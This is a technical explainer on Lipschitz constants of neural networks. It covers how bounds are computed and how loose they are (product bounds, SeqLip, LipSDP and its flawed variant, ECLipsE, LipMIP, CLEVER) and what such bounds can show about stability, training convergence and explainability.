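# Lipschitz bounds as evidence about neural networks: stable outputs, convergent training and explainability

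## What a Lipschitz constant is and what it is asked to show

A Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, then moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most three times that distance, from any starting point. The idea comes from nineteenth-century analysis and is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Neural network researchers took it up in the 2010s, after finding that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give a wrong answer. They wanted to prove that such failures could not happen. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), says this property governs robustness, performance on new data and the course of training. Some engineers now also offer it as evidence that a network is explainable.

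### Networks, gradients and norms

A neural network is a function of two lists of numbers. One is the input x, such as the pixel values of an image. The other is the parameters θ, mostly weights, which training adjusts. The output f(x; θ) may be a single number, such as a predicted electric current, or a list of scores, one for each class an image might belong to. In a feed-forward network, the data pass through a sequence of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

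A loss function measures how wrong an output is. If the loss is half the squared error, a prediction of 3 when the true value is 5 has a loss of ½(3 − 5)² = 2. The gradient of a function with a single output is the list of its slopes, one for each variable. For example, the gradient of g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ is (3, 4) at every point. The simplest form of training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

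The slopes of a function with several outputs form a matrix called the Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For example, at the point (1, 3), the Jacobian of the function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁, x₁x₂) has rows (2, 0) and (3, 1).

Comparing the sizes of two changes requires a norm, a measure of length. For the vector (3, −4), the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 7. The l2 or Euclidean norm is the ordinary length, √(9 + 16) = 5, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, 4. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, and it equals the largest singular value. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the length of (1, 0) and stretches no vector by a larger factor, so its spectral norm is 3.

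### The constant, and bounds on it

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

Here, as in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018), the Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. Many papers use the term for any L that satisfies the inequality, and the difference matters for what follows.

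The value of a Lipschitz constant depends on the norm. For g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the constant is 5 if we measure input changes in the l2 norm. It is 7 in the l-infinity norm, which lets both inputs change by the full amount at once, and 4 in the l1 norm, where the worst case puts the whole change in x₂. A reported constant is incomplete without the norms used for the input and the output, which may differ.

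Three functions of one variable show what the condition excludes. The function x has constant 1. The function x² has no global constant, because its slope 2x grows without limit, but it has constant 20 on the interval from 0 to 10. The function √x has no finite constant on any interval that begins at zero, however short, because it rises too steeply there. Between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a hundred times the step, and between 0 and 0.00000001 it rises by 0.0001, ten thousand times the step. From 0.25 upwards, its constant is 1.

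These examples all read the constant off the slope, and that is legitimate in general. For a differentiable function on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the gradient, or of the Jacobian if there are several outputs. The matrix norm has to match the vector norm, so Euclidean lengths go with the spectral norm. The argument has two halves:

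- Walk from x to y in a straight line. The total change in f is the sum of the small changes along the way, and each is at most the largest Jacobian norm times the length of the small step. So the constant is no larger than the largest Jacobian norm.
- At any point, take a very short step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. The ratio of output change to input change approaches the Jacobian norm at that point, and the constant must be at least as large as every such ratio.

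Convexity matters in the first half, because the line has to stay inside the region. A function equal to 0 between 0 and 1, equal to 1 between 1.1 and 2, and undefined in the gap has slope zero everywhere, yet its Lipschitz constant is 10. (Strictly, "largest" means the supremum, the least number that no slope exceeds; a function may approach it without reaching it.)

A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but its Lipschitz constant is still the largest Jacobian norm over the points where the Jacobian exists. Scaman and Virmaux justify this with Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function is differentiable at almost every point. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear, up to an added constant, on each of them. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) gives the Lipschitz constant of such a network with one output as the largest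 gradient norm in any region.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. In practice, people usually compute a Lipschitz bound, a number that is provably at least as large as the constant and possibly far larger. For example, Scaman and Virmaux list the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, as 1. Luo and colleagues show that it is ¼, so 1 is a valid bound but not the constant itself. An estimate found by sampling inputs can be too low because the sample may miss the place where the function is steepest, so it is not a Lipschitz bound.

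The global Lipschitz constant has to satisfy the inequality for every possible input, while a local constant has to do so only within a stated region, such as a small ball around one image, and so can never exceed the global one. A network may be very steep in a part of input space that no real image occupies and nearly flat around the images of interest. The local constant is then more informative, but anyone who quotes it has to name the region, because it applies only there.

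### Three functions that are easy to confuse

So far f has been a function of the network's input. People also make Lipschitz claims about at least two other functions that arise from a trained network, and the shared vocabulary makes them easy to confuse.

A model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, illustrates all of them. Suppose we train it on one example, with input 10 and true value 5, and the loss is half the squared error. The weight that fits is w = 0.5.

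| Function | What varies | Name of the constant or bound | Value in the one-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to output | the input, with the parameters fixed | input–output constant, L | 0.5 |
| Parameters to loss | the parameters, with the data fixed | gradient bound, G, and smoothness constant, S | G = 150 for w between −1 and 1; S = 100 |
| Input to explanation | the input, with the parameters and the method of explanation fixed | Lipschitz constant of the explanation | 0, if the explanation is the gradient |

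The gradient bound G caps the size of the loss gradient with respect to the parameters, so it is a Lipschitz bound on the loss. Here the gradient is 10(10w − 5), which reaches 150 in size at w = −1. The gradient is unbounded over all values of w, so G exists only because the range of w is limited. The smoothness constant S is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient and caps the curvature of the loss. If the training example is replaced by one with input 1,000 and true value 500, the same weight fits and L stays at 0.5, but G rises to 1.5 million and S to one million. Both are 10,000 times their earlier values, so the behaviour of the loss cannot be inferred from L.

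The literature on larger networks also distinguishes the two spaces. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses one constant for the network's input and another for its parameters, and notes that the parameter constant is hard to compute because the search must run over parameters and inputs together. When the weights are limited in size, a proposition in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a bound for the map from parameters to output, before the loss is applied. For a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and one output, with all inputs and parameters between −1 and 1, the formula gives 92,400. This bound is valid but of little use for a network this small, since it guarantees only that changing every parameter by at most 0.001 changes the output by at most 92.4.

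The third function is an attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its part in one prediction. The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The scores change with the input, so the attribution may have a Lipschitz constant of its own. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists Lipschitz stability among the properties one may demand of an attribution and reports that raw gradients lack it in practice.

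A stable output does not guarantee a stable gradient. The function sin(100x)/100 stays between −0.01 and 0.01, and its input–output Lipschitz constant is 1. Its gradient, cos(100x), swings from 1 to −1 when x moves by about 0.03, and has a Lipschitz constant of 100. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, found the same pattern in an image classifier. When they slightly altered a photograph of a bull mastiff, the probability of the predicted class went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient-based explanation changed remarkably. To limit how far the scores of their attribution method can move, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, must assume one Lipschitz constant for the model and another for its input gradient. They add that both are generally intractable for deep networks.

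### Why having a constant proves little

For most architectures, Lipschitz continuity follows from the design, so it is not a finding about a particular network. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds a constant vector has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm of W, and the ReLU has constant 1. When one function feeds another, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the combined function. For example, if the first at most doubles a change and the second at most triples it, together they magnify the change at most sixfold. Any finite stack of such layers therefore has a finite constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this covers every feed-forward network built from standard layers, apart from attention layers, which have no global constant. This includes networks with random weights and networks that misclassify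 every image in their test set.

They also point out that a classifier that ever changes its answer cannot itself be Lipschitz, because its predicted class jumps at the boundary between classes. The Lipschitz constant instead describes the scores used to choose the class.

How much a Lipschitz bound tells us depends on its size. With L = 2, an input change of 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.02. If the best bound we have is a million, the same change might move the output by 10,000, which for most purposes is no limit. Bounds this large arise easily because the product over layers can grow exponentially with depth, as *Parseval Networks* (2017) warned. For example, twenty layers that each have spectral norm 2 give a bound slightly above a million.

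### From Fourier series to adversarial examples

The Lipschitz condition goes back to 1864, when Rudolf Lipschitz, in *De explicatione per series trigonometricas instituenda functionum unius variabilis arbitrariarum*, asked whether a Fourier series, a sum of sines and cosines, still converges to a function that has infinitely many maxima and minima in a finite interval. His teacher Dirichlet had left this question open. Lipschitz showed that the series does converge to the function if, over a small step δ, the function changes by less than a constant times some positive power of δ. The modern Lipschitz condition is the case where the power is one. About a decade later he used the condition to show when a differential equation has a unique solution, and most textbooks now introduce it in that context.

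The use of Lipschitz constants in deep learning begins with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They described images that look the same as ordinary ones to a person but that a network misclassifies, and named them adversarial examples. To study how a small disturbance could grow as it passes through a network, they bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer and multiplied these bounds to get one for the whole network. Scaman and Virmaux, who looked for precedents, knew of no earlier upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. Szegedy and colleagues published layer bounds for AlexNet, the image classifier that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The product of the bounds for its eight layers is about 793,000.

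Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. Brau and colleagues are less careful and come close to treating a large bound as the explanation of the failures. Caution is justified because the product of the layers' spectral norms can exceed the network's Lipschitz constant even in the simplest cases. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two weight matrices, each with spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. But the network simply returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

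### The claims to be judged

Authors who put forward a Lipschitz bound usually want it to support one or more of three claims.

**Inference stability** means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. The input–output constant measures nearly this, so the argument from the constant to stability is short. The dispute is over how tight the bound is, which norm it uses, which region it covers, and whether it is small enough for the disturbances the system will meet.

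**Training convergence** means that the training procedure settles, in one of several senses. The gradient of the loss may shrink to zero. The average regret may shrink to zero, where regret is the procedure's accumulated loss minus the loss that the best fixed parameters would have accumulated. Or the loss may reach its lowest possible value, which is a much stronger result than a vanishing gradient because the gradient can also vanish at poor solutions. Training changes the parameters but not the data, so the constants that enter convergence proofs directly are G and S.

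**Explainability** is the loosest of the claims. It is most explicit in work on power converters, where *AI Explainability for Power Electronics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats stable inference and convergent training as together making up a model's "mathematical explainability". Elsewhere in the field, people who ask for an explanation want to know why a model gave a particular output, and they want the answer to be faithful, meaning that it reports what the model computes. A limit on how fast the output can change doesn't by itself provide such an explanation, so the claim is only as strong as the further premise that connects the two.

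## Computing a bound for a trained network and checking how loose it is

All three claims rely on computing a Lipschitz bound. The method that takes the least computation is the product bound of Szegedy and colleagues, which multiplies together a constant for each layer. It is fast even for a large network, but the result can be thousands of times the true constant. Other methods give tighter bounds, but the computation they need rises steeply with the size of the network. A lower bound on the true constant shows how much further any of these bounds could be tightened at most.

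### The product bound, layer by layer

For a layer with weight matrix W, the number needed is the spectral norm of W, and the usual way to find it is power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute WᵀWv, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged.
3. Divide the result by its length to get a new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the length of Wv.

Each pass multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest value comes to dominate. If s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values, each pass multiplies the size of the rest of v, relative to the leading part, by at most (s₂/s₁)². The error in the returned number is eventually multiplied by about (s₂/s₁)⁴ per pass. If W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) and v starts with equal parts of both directions, the length of Wv is 2.236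 at the start, 2.984 after one pass and 2.9998 after two.

All of these values are below 3 because power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below. W cannot stretch a vector of length 1 by more than its spectral norm. A product of such estimates is therefore not guaranteed to be a Lipschitz bound. For a proof, one can compute all the singular values if the matrix is small enough, or use a quantity that is never below the spectral norm, such as the square root of the Frobenius norm of WᵀW. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, this quantity is 3.009, and the fourth root of the Frobenius norm of (WᵀW)² is a tighter 3.0001.

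A convolution, which slides a small kernel of weights across an image, is also multiplication by a matrix W, but W is often too large to store. Scaman and Virmaux instead use the fact that WᵀWv is the gradient, with respect to v, of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖², where f is the layer. Standard deep learning software computes that gradient without forming W. The norm of the kernel itself is generally not the layer's Lipschitz constant. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1) adds each entry of a signal to the next. Its norm is √2, but the layer doubles almost every entry of a long constant signal, so the layer's constant is close to 2.

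The remaining components have simple Lipschitz constants in the l2 norm. Luo and colleagues derive the constants for the sigmoid and softmax, and the rules for sums and joined outputs.

| Component | Constant, or bound on it |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 |
| Sigmoid | ¼ |
| Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | ½ |
| Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window | 1, if the windows do not overlap |
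| Batch normalisation, after training | the largest factor by which it scales any channel |
| Residual block x + g(x) | at most 1 plus the constant of the branch g |
| Two branches with constants a and b, outputs joined end to end | at most √(a² + b²) |

Using 1 instead of ¼ as the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant makes the bound for a network with three sigmoid layers 64 times larger than necessary. Using too small a constant is worse, because the product may then not be a valid upper bound. Scaman and Virmaux list max-pooling at 1 without a condition, but with overlapping windows of two entries, max-pooling maps (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1) and the zero vector to zero. An input change of length 1 therefore produces an output change of length √2.

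A residual block adds a correction to its unchanged input, so its bound is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the correction. If that constant is 0.1 in each of fifty blocks, multiplying their bounds gives 1.1⁵⁰, about 117.

### How loose the product can be

The product equals the true constant only if each layer delivers its output in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the activations in between let that direction through. Trained networks rarely come close to this. (Some architectures keep the slack small by preserving lengths at every layer.)

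The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its product bound is 2. A chain of ten such blocks still outputs x and has constant 1, but its product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Merging the last matrix of each block with the first matrix of the next does not lower the bound, because the merged matrix has spectral norm 2, the product of the two original norms.

Scaman and Virmaux measured the gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant on trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, they could estimate the true constant closely by searching a fine grid for the steepest point. The estimate was 6.56 for a four-layer network, where the product bound was 33, and 17.1 for a ten-layer network, where the bound was 19,248. Going from four layers to ten increased the estimate less than threefold and the bound almost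 600-fold.

### Why nobody computes the constant exactly for large networks

In principle, one could compute the gradient norm in every linear region of a ReLU network and keep the largest, but there are often too many regions to visit. With ℓ layers, n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs, the number of regions can be on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d). For three layers and n = 100, that is 10⁸ regions with two inputs and 10⁴⁰ with ten.

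Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, showed that even approximating it is hard for the l1 and l-infinity norms. Their result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of N^(1−c) for any positive c, where N is the size of the network's description. The guaranteed error factor must therefore be allowed to grow almost in proportion to N.

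Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, largely ruled out an algorithm that is fast whenever the network has few inputs. Under the same hypothesis, visiting the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. They also found exceptions, such as networks built to be convex in their input, whose l1 constant can be computed in polynomial time.

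These theorems are about the hardest networks of a given size, so the bound for a particular trained network need not be loose. The methods below are all meant to do better than the worst case.

### Using what is known about activations

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a feed-forward network is a product of weight matrices with a diagonal matrix between each consecutive pair. The diagonal entries are the slopes of the activations, which in a ReLU network are 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for neurons that are off. The product bound replaces each diagonal matrix by its largest possible norm, 1. It therefore ignores that the diagonal matrix may reduce the alignment between the directions one layer stretches most and those the next layer stretches most.

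SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's method, restores some of this. It splits the long product into factors that each contain one diagonal matrix, and searches for the pattern of slopes that makes each factor largest. With up to about 20 neurons per layer, it can try every on/off pattern. If the leading directions of neighbouring layers are unrelated and each matrix has one dominant singular value, SeqLip reduces the figure by a factor of about π per activation layer, or nearly 100 for a network with five weight matrices. On the ten-layer network above, it lowered the figure from 19,248 to 2,463. On AlexNet it lowered the figure from 36 million to 5.5 million, but Scaman and Virmaux had to use a greedy search and keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. A greedy search may miss the worst pattern, so the AlexNet figure is an estimate and not a Lipschitz bound.

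LipSDP gives a real bound. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, started from a fact about single neurons. When the input of a ReLU, tanh or sigmoid changes by Δv, its output changes by some Δz that lies between 0 and Δv. This is the slope constraint, and it is equivalent to the inequality

Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

Now write Δx for the change in the network's input and Δf for the change in its output. The method looks for the smallest number ρ for which there are non-negative weights λᵢ, one per neuron, such that

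‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0

for all values of Δx and the Δzᵢ. The sum can never be negative, because of the slope constraint. So the inequality forces ‖Δf‖² to be at most ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. The left side is quadratic in the changes, and requiring it never to be positive amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under a condition of this kind is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which standard solvers can find the global optimum.

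For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, while the product bound is 2. If ρ and both weights are 1, the left side of the inequality simplifies to −(Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)², which is never positive, so LipSDP proves the exact constant. This works because the two neurons respond in the same direction and the output layer subtracts one from the other.

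On ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), however, LipSDP returns 2, the same as the product. Its slope constraint applies to each neuron separately, so it allows both neurons to pass on a change in full at the same time. That never happens in this network, because one neuron is off whenever the other is on. But this depends on the biases, which LipSDP does not use. ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x) has the same weight matrices, and its slope is 2 between −1 and 1. Any bound computed from the weights alone must hold for both functions, so it cannot be below 2. For the same reason, no such bound can be below 1,024 for the chain of ten blocks.

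Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) report a related failure in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*. The MaxMin activation, which sorts a pair of numbers, has Lipschitz constant 1. LipSDP cannot recover that value when MaxMin is rewritten in terms of ReLUs, so they had to derive new constraints for MaxMin.

### A variant of LipSDP that was wrong

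Fazlyab and colleagues offered LipSDP in three versions. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight for each layer, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one for each neuron. LipSDP-Network adds constraints that link pairs of neurons, and was supposed to be the most accurate. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that these extra constraints are false.

A counterexample to LipSDP-Network has one input and two hidden tanh neurons. Its output closely follows a cosine for inputs between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1, yet LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number as a bound. The error comes from the pair constraint, which applies the slope rule to the difference between two neurons as if that difference were itself a neuron. Here, both neurons always receive the same change in input, so the difference between their inputs stays constant. The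 constraint then requires the difference between their outputs, which is the network's output, to stay constant too.

The other two versions are valid, and later papers use them. The accuracy that Fazlyab and colleagues reported also calls for some caution, because they judged their bounds partly against a "naive lower bound", the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. For a ReLU network, this norm can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the norm is 2.

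### Cost, and the faster successors

On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one with 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. Fazlyab and colleagues split deep networks into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece and multiplied the results. This took 12 minutes for a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, but each split brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

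In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) avoided the cuts by showing that the condition on the one large matrix is exactly equivalent to a sequence of conditions on small matrices, one per layer, each depending on the result of the one before. Their algorithm goes through the layers in order and chooses each layer's weights λ by solving a small semidefinite program. It loses a little accuracy because it fixes the weights of early layers before it reaches the later ones. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the semidefinite program with a formula.

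According to Xu and Sivaranjani, the computation needed for a network with n hidden layers of m neurons grows in proportion to n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. In their tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron no longer finished within 15 minutes at 30 layers, and LipSDP-Layer no longer did at 50. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds on 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, while ECLipsE took more than half an hour on 50 layers once the width reached 300.

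ECLipsE-Fast trades tightness for speed. Its formula can lower the product bound by a factor of at most √2 per hidden layer. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), whose exact Lipschitz constant is 1, the product bound is 2 and ECLipsE-Fast gives √2. The largest possible improvement is a factor of 2 with two hidden layers and about 34 million with 50.

More recent work has not removed this trade-off. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product bound. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, that ECLipsE-Fast is typically looser, and that some newer closed-form variants often fall between the two.

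When a paper claims to have split LipSDP by layer, it is also worth checking what each layer's program computes. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) divides LipSDP into fully independent programs, one per layer. By the paper's own theorem, the solution for each layer is the square of its spectral norm, so multiplying the solutions and taking the square root gives the product bound again.

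### Bounds for a stated region

Once the inputs are restricted to a region, the bound depends on the added constants. For inputs between 2 and 4 to the chain of ten blocks, the first ReLU in every block is always on and the second is always off, so each block has a slope of exactly 1 and the bound for the chain is also 1. If the region contains 0, each ReLU may be on or off, and the bound goes back up.

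Fast-Lip, a method from 2018, computes a range for every neuron's input over the region, marks the neurons that are certainly on or off, and allows the others any slope from 0 to 1. It then bounds the entries of the Jacobian. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) combine the same idea with their layer-by-layer semidefinite programs in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. They bound how far each neuron's input can move within a ball around a given point, narrow the slope range accordingly, and carry the result to the next layer. As the ball shrinks, their bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre, which is the best possible bound. If the ranges are so wide that most neurons could be either on or off, the bound is little better than a global one.

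In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) add a test that can show that a local bound is exact. Their semidefinite programs are impractical for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that gives the same outputs near the chosen input.

LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, computes the local Lipschitz constant exactly. It gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on, writes the network and its gradient as linear constraints on these variables, and maximises the norm of the gradient. Solvers for such mixed-integer programs can discard large groups of on/off patterns at once. They can still take exponential time, but stopping them early gives a valid upper bound. The method covers the l1 and l-infinity norms. It is exact under a mild condition that excludes coincidences such as two neurons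 of a one-input network switching at the same point. This happens in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but even a tiny change to one bias removes the coincidence.

### Bounding the constant from below

To tell how loose an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is, we need a lower bound to compare it with. We can get one by taking any two inputs and dividing the distance between their outputs by the distance between the inputs. The norm of the Jacobian at any point where the network is differentiable is also a lower bound. A successful adversarial attack gives another, because it finds a small change in the input that causes a large change in the output.

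A single gradient larger than a claimed bound refutes it. The cosine-like network of Pauli and colleagues has slope 0.93 at x = −1, so computing the gradient there would have shown that LipSDP-Network's bound was too low. But no number of sampled gradients can prove a bound. For example, ReLU(1000x − 500) − ReLU(1000x − 501) climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.501 and is flat everywhere else. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, but if we compute the gradient at 100 random points between 0 and 1, there is about a 90% chance that every gradient is zero.

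Searching for steep places is of limited help. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear region, so its norm gives gradient ascent no direction to follow. The alternatives are to search for a pair of inputs with a large ratio or to use methods that need no gradient. Scaman and Virmaux tried simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some steps in the wrong direction to escape local peaks. On the ten-layer network it found a slope of only 5.8, while the largest gradient over the training data was 10 and the grid search found 17.

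Automatic differentiation can also return a wrong slope exactly at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x. PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, takes the slope of the ReLU at zero to be 0, so it reports a slope of 2 at x = 0 instead of 1. Random inputs almost never hit a kink, but an all-black image can if the network has no added constants.

CLEVER, another method from 2018, estimates the true maximum gradient norm by extrapolating from samples. It draws many batches of random points from a ball around an input and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, gives the family of distributions that such maxima should approximately follow. CLEVER fits a distribution from this family with a finite upper endpoint and uses that endpoint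 as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

The estimate can be too high or too low, and because it relies on sampling, it can miss small regions where the output changes sharply. If the gradients are zero or tiny at almost every point and the output changes in a few narrow steps, as in the function above, all the batch maxima are tiny and so is the estimate. This is called gradient masking, and some defences against adversarial attacks produce it by accident. Ian Goodfellow pointed out in 2018 that it makes CLEVER report a network as much safer than it is.

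### The methods compared with the exact value

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP, which computes the exact Lipschitz constant, to check how close other methods come to it on two kinds of small ReLU network. The first kind had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. They computed the constant over small regions in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The second kind had ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, and they computed the constant over the whole unit cube. The table gives each result as a multiple of the exact constant in the l-infinity norm.

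| Method | What it returns | Digits: multiple of exact value | Digits: seconds | Unit cube: multiple of exact value | Unit cube: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | upper bound | 3.13 | under 0.001 | 10.97 | under 0.001 |
| SeqLip | estimate | 2.20 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.02 |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 2.14 | 21 | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | 1.63 | 0.002 | 4.88 | 0.001 |
| LipMIP with fractional on/off values | upper bound | 1.39 | 0.2 | 4.62 | 0.03 |
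| LipMIP | exact value | 1 | 69 | 1 | 39 |
| CLEVER | estimate | 0.63 | 21 | 1.28 | 1.8 |
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.3 |

The best upper bound depends on the region. On the small regions, Fast-Lip gave a tighter bound than LipSDP and was about ten thousand times faster, because it could establish that many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the region. It could not do this over the whole cube, where LipSDP's bound was far tighter. The comparison slightly disadvantages LipSDP, which bounds the global l2 constant, so its result has to be converted to a different norm and covers inputs outside the region. CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low in one test and 28% too high in the other. In the first test, it took about sixty times as long as plain sampling and was only slightly more accurate.

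Sampling gradients also worked fairly well, giving estimates of more than half the true constant in both tests. But these networks are tiny, and Jordan and Dimakis found that the estimates' error grew during training, so a method that does well on an untrained network may do much worse once the network is trained.

### What happens as networks grow

For large networks there is no exact value to compare with, but for networks with random weights there is now a theory. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks as they are before training, with weights drawn from a variant of the usual starting distribution. If the added constants are zero and the layers are wide enough, the l2 constant is, with high probability, within a fixed factor of

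√(d · (1 + ln L)),

where d is the number of inputs and L here is the number of hidden layers. The width does not appear, and depth hardly matters: going from 10 to 20 hidden layers raises the formula by 10%. In the l-infinity norm the constant is larger and grows in proportion to d instead of √d.

On the same networks, the product bound grows much faster than the Lipschitz constant. A wide square matrix from this distribution has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so ten more layers multiply the bound by about 33,000, and nearly all of that increase is slack. The gradient at one arbitrary point gives a lower bound that is much closer to the constant than the product bound is. For lp norms with p from 2 to infinity, it is within a factor of about √(1 + ln L), again up to a fixed multiple.

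The theory is less complete for networks with nonzero biases. Dirksen and colleagues prove that adding biases never makes a network's Lipschitz constant smaller, which is consistent with the two functions above with slopes 1 and 2. For common random initializations, their upper estimate grows with the square root of the depth, and the true constant lies between this estimate and the formula for zero biases.

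Training changes the weights, so these results may not hold for trained networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh compared the product bound with a lower bound, the largest gradient norm over the data, for trained networks across a range of architectures and datasets. They too found that the lower bound was closer to the true Lipschitz constant. As width increases, both bounds tend to rise until the network is just large enough to fit its training data, and then fall.

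For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, Scaman and Virmaux report a product bound of 4.5 million, while the steepest slope they found is 108. The true constant could be anywhere between the two. It is probably much closer to 108, but a guarantee about perturbed inputs can only use the 4.5 million bound.

### A procedure for reporting a bound

Someone who computes a bound, or asks a supplier for one, can proceed as follows.

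1. State the function, the norms and the region. In a classifier, say whether the output is the scores or the probabilities after the softmax. Include any rescaling of the input: if the software divides pixel values by 0.25 before the first layer, the constant per unit of pixel value is four times that of the layers alone. The region is essential for a network with standard attention layers.
2. Compute the product bound, with spectral norms that are exact or err upwards.
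3. Compute a lower bound. Take the largest Jacobian norm over the test data and over random points in the region, then try to beat it with attacks or a search over pairs of inputs. Use the same norms as for the upper bound.
4. Divide the upper bound by the lower bound. A ratio below 1 means that one of the two computations is wrong. A ratio of 1.5 means that no method, however expensive, can reduce the upper bound by more than a third.
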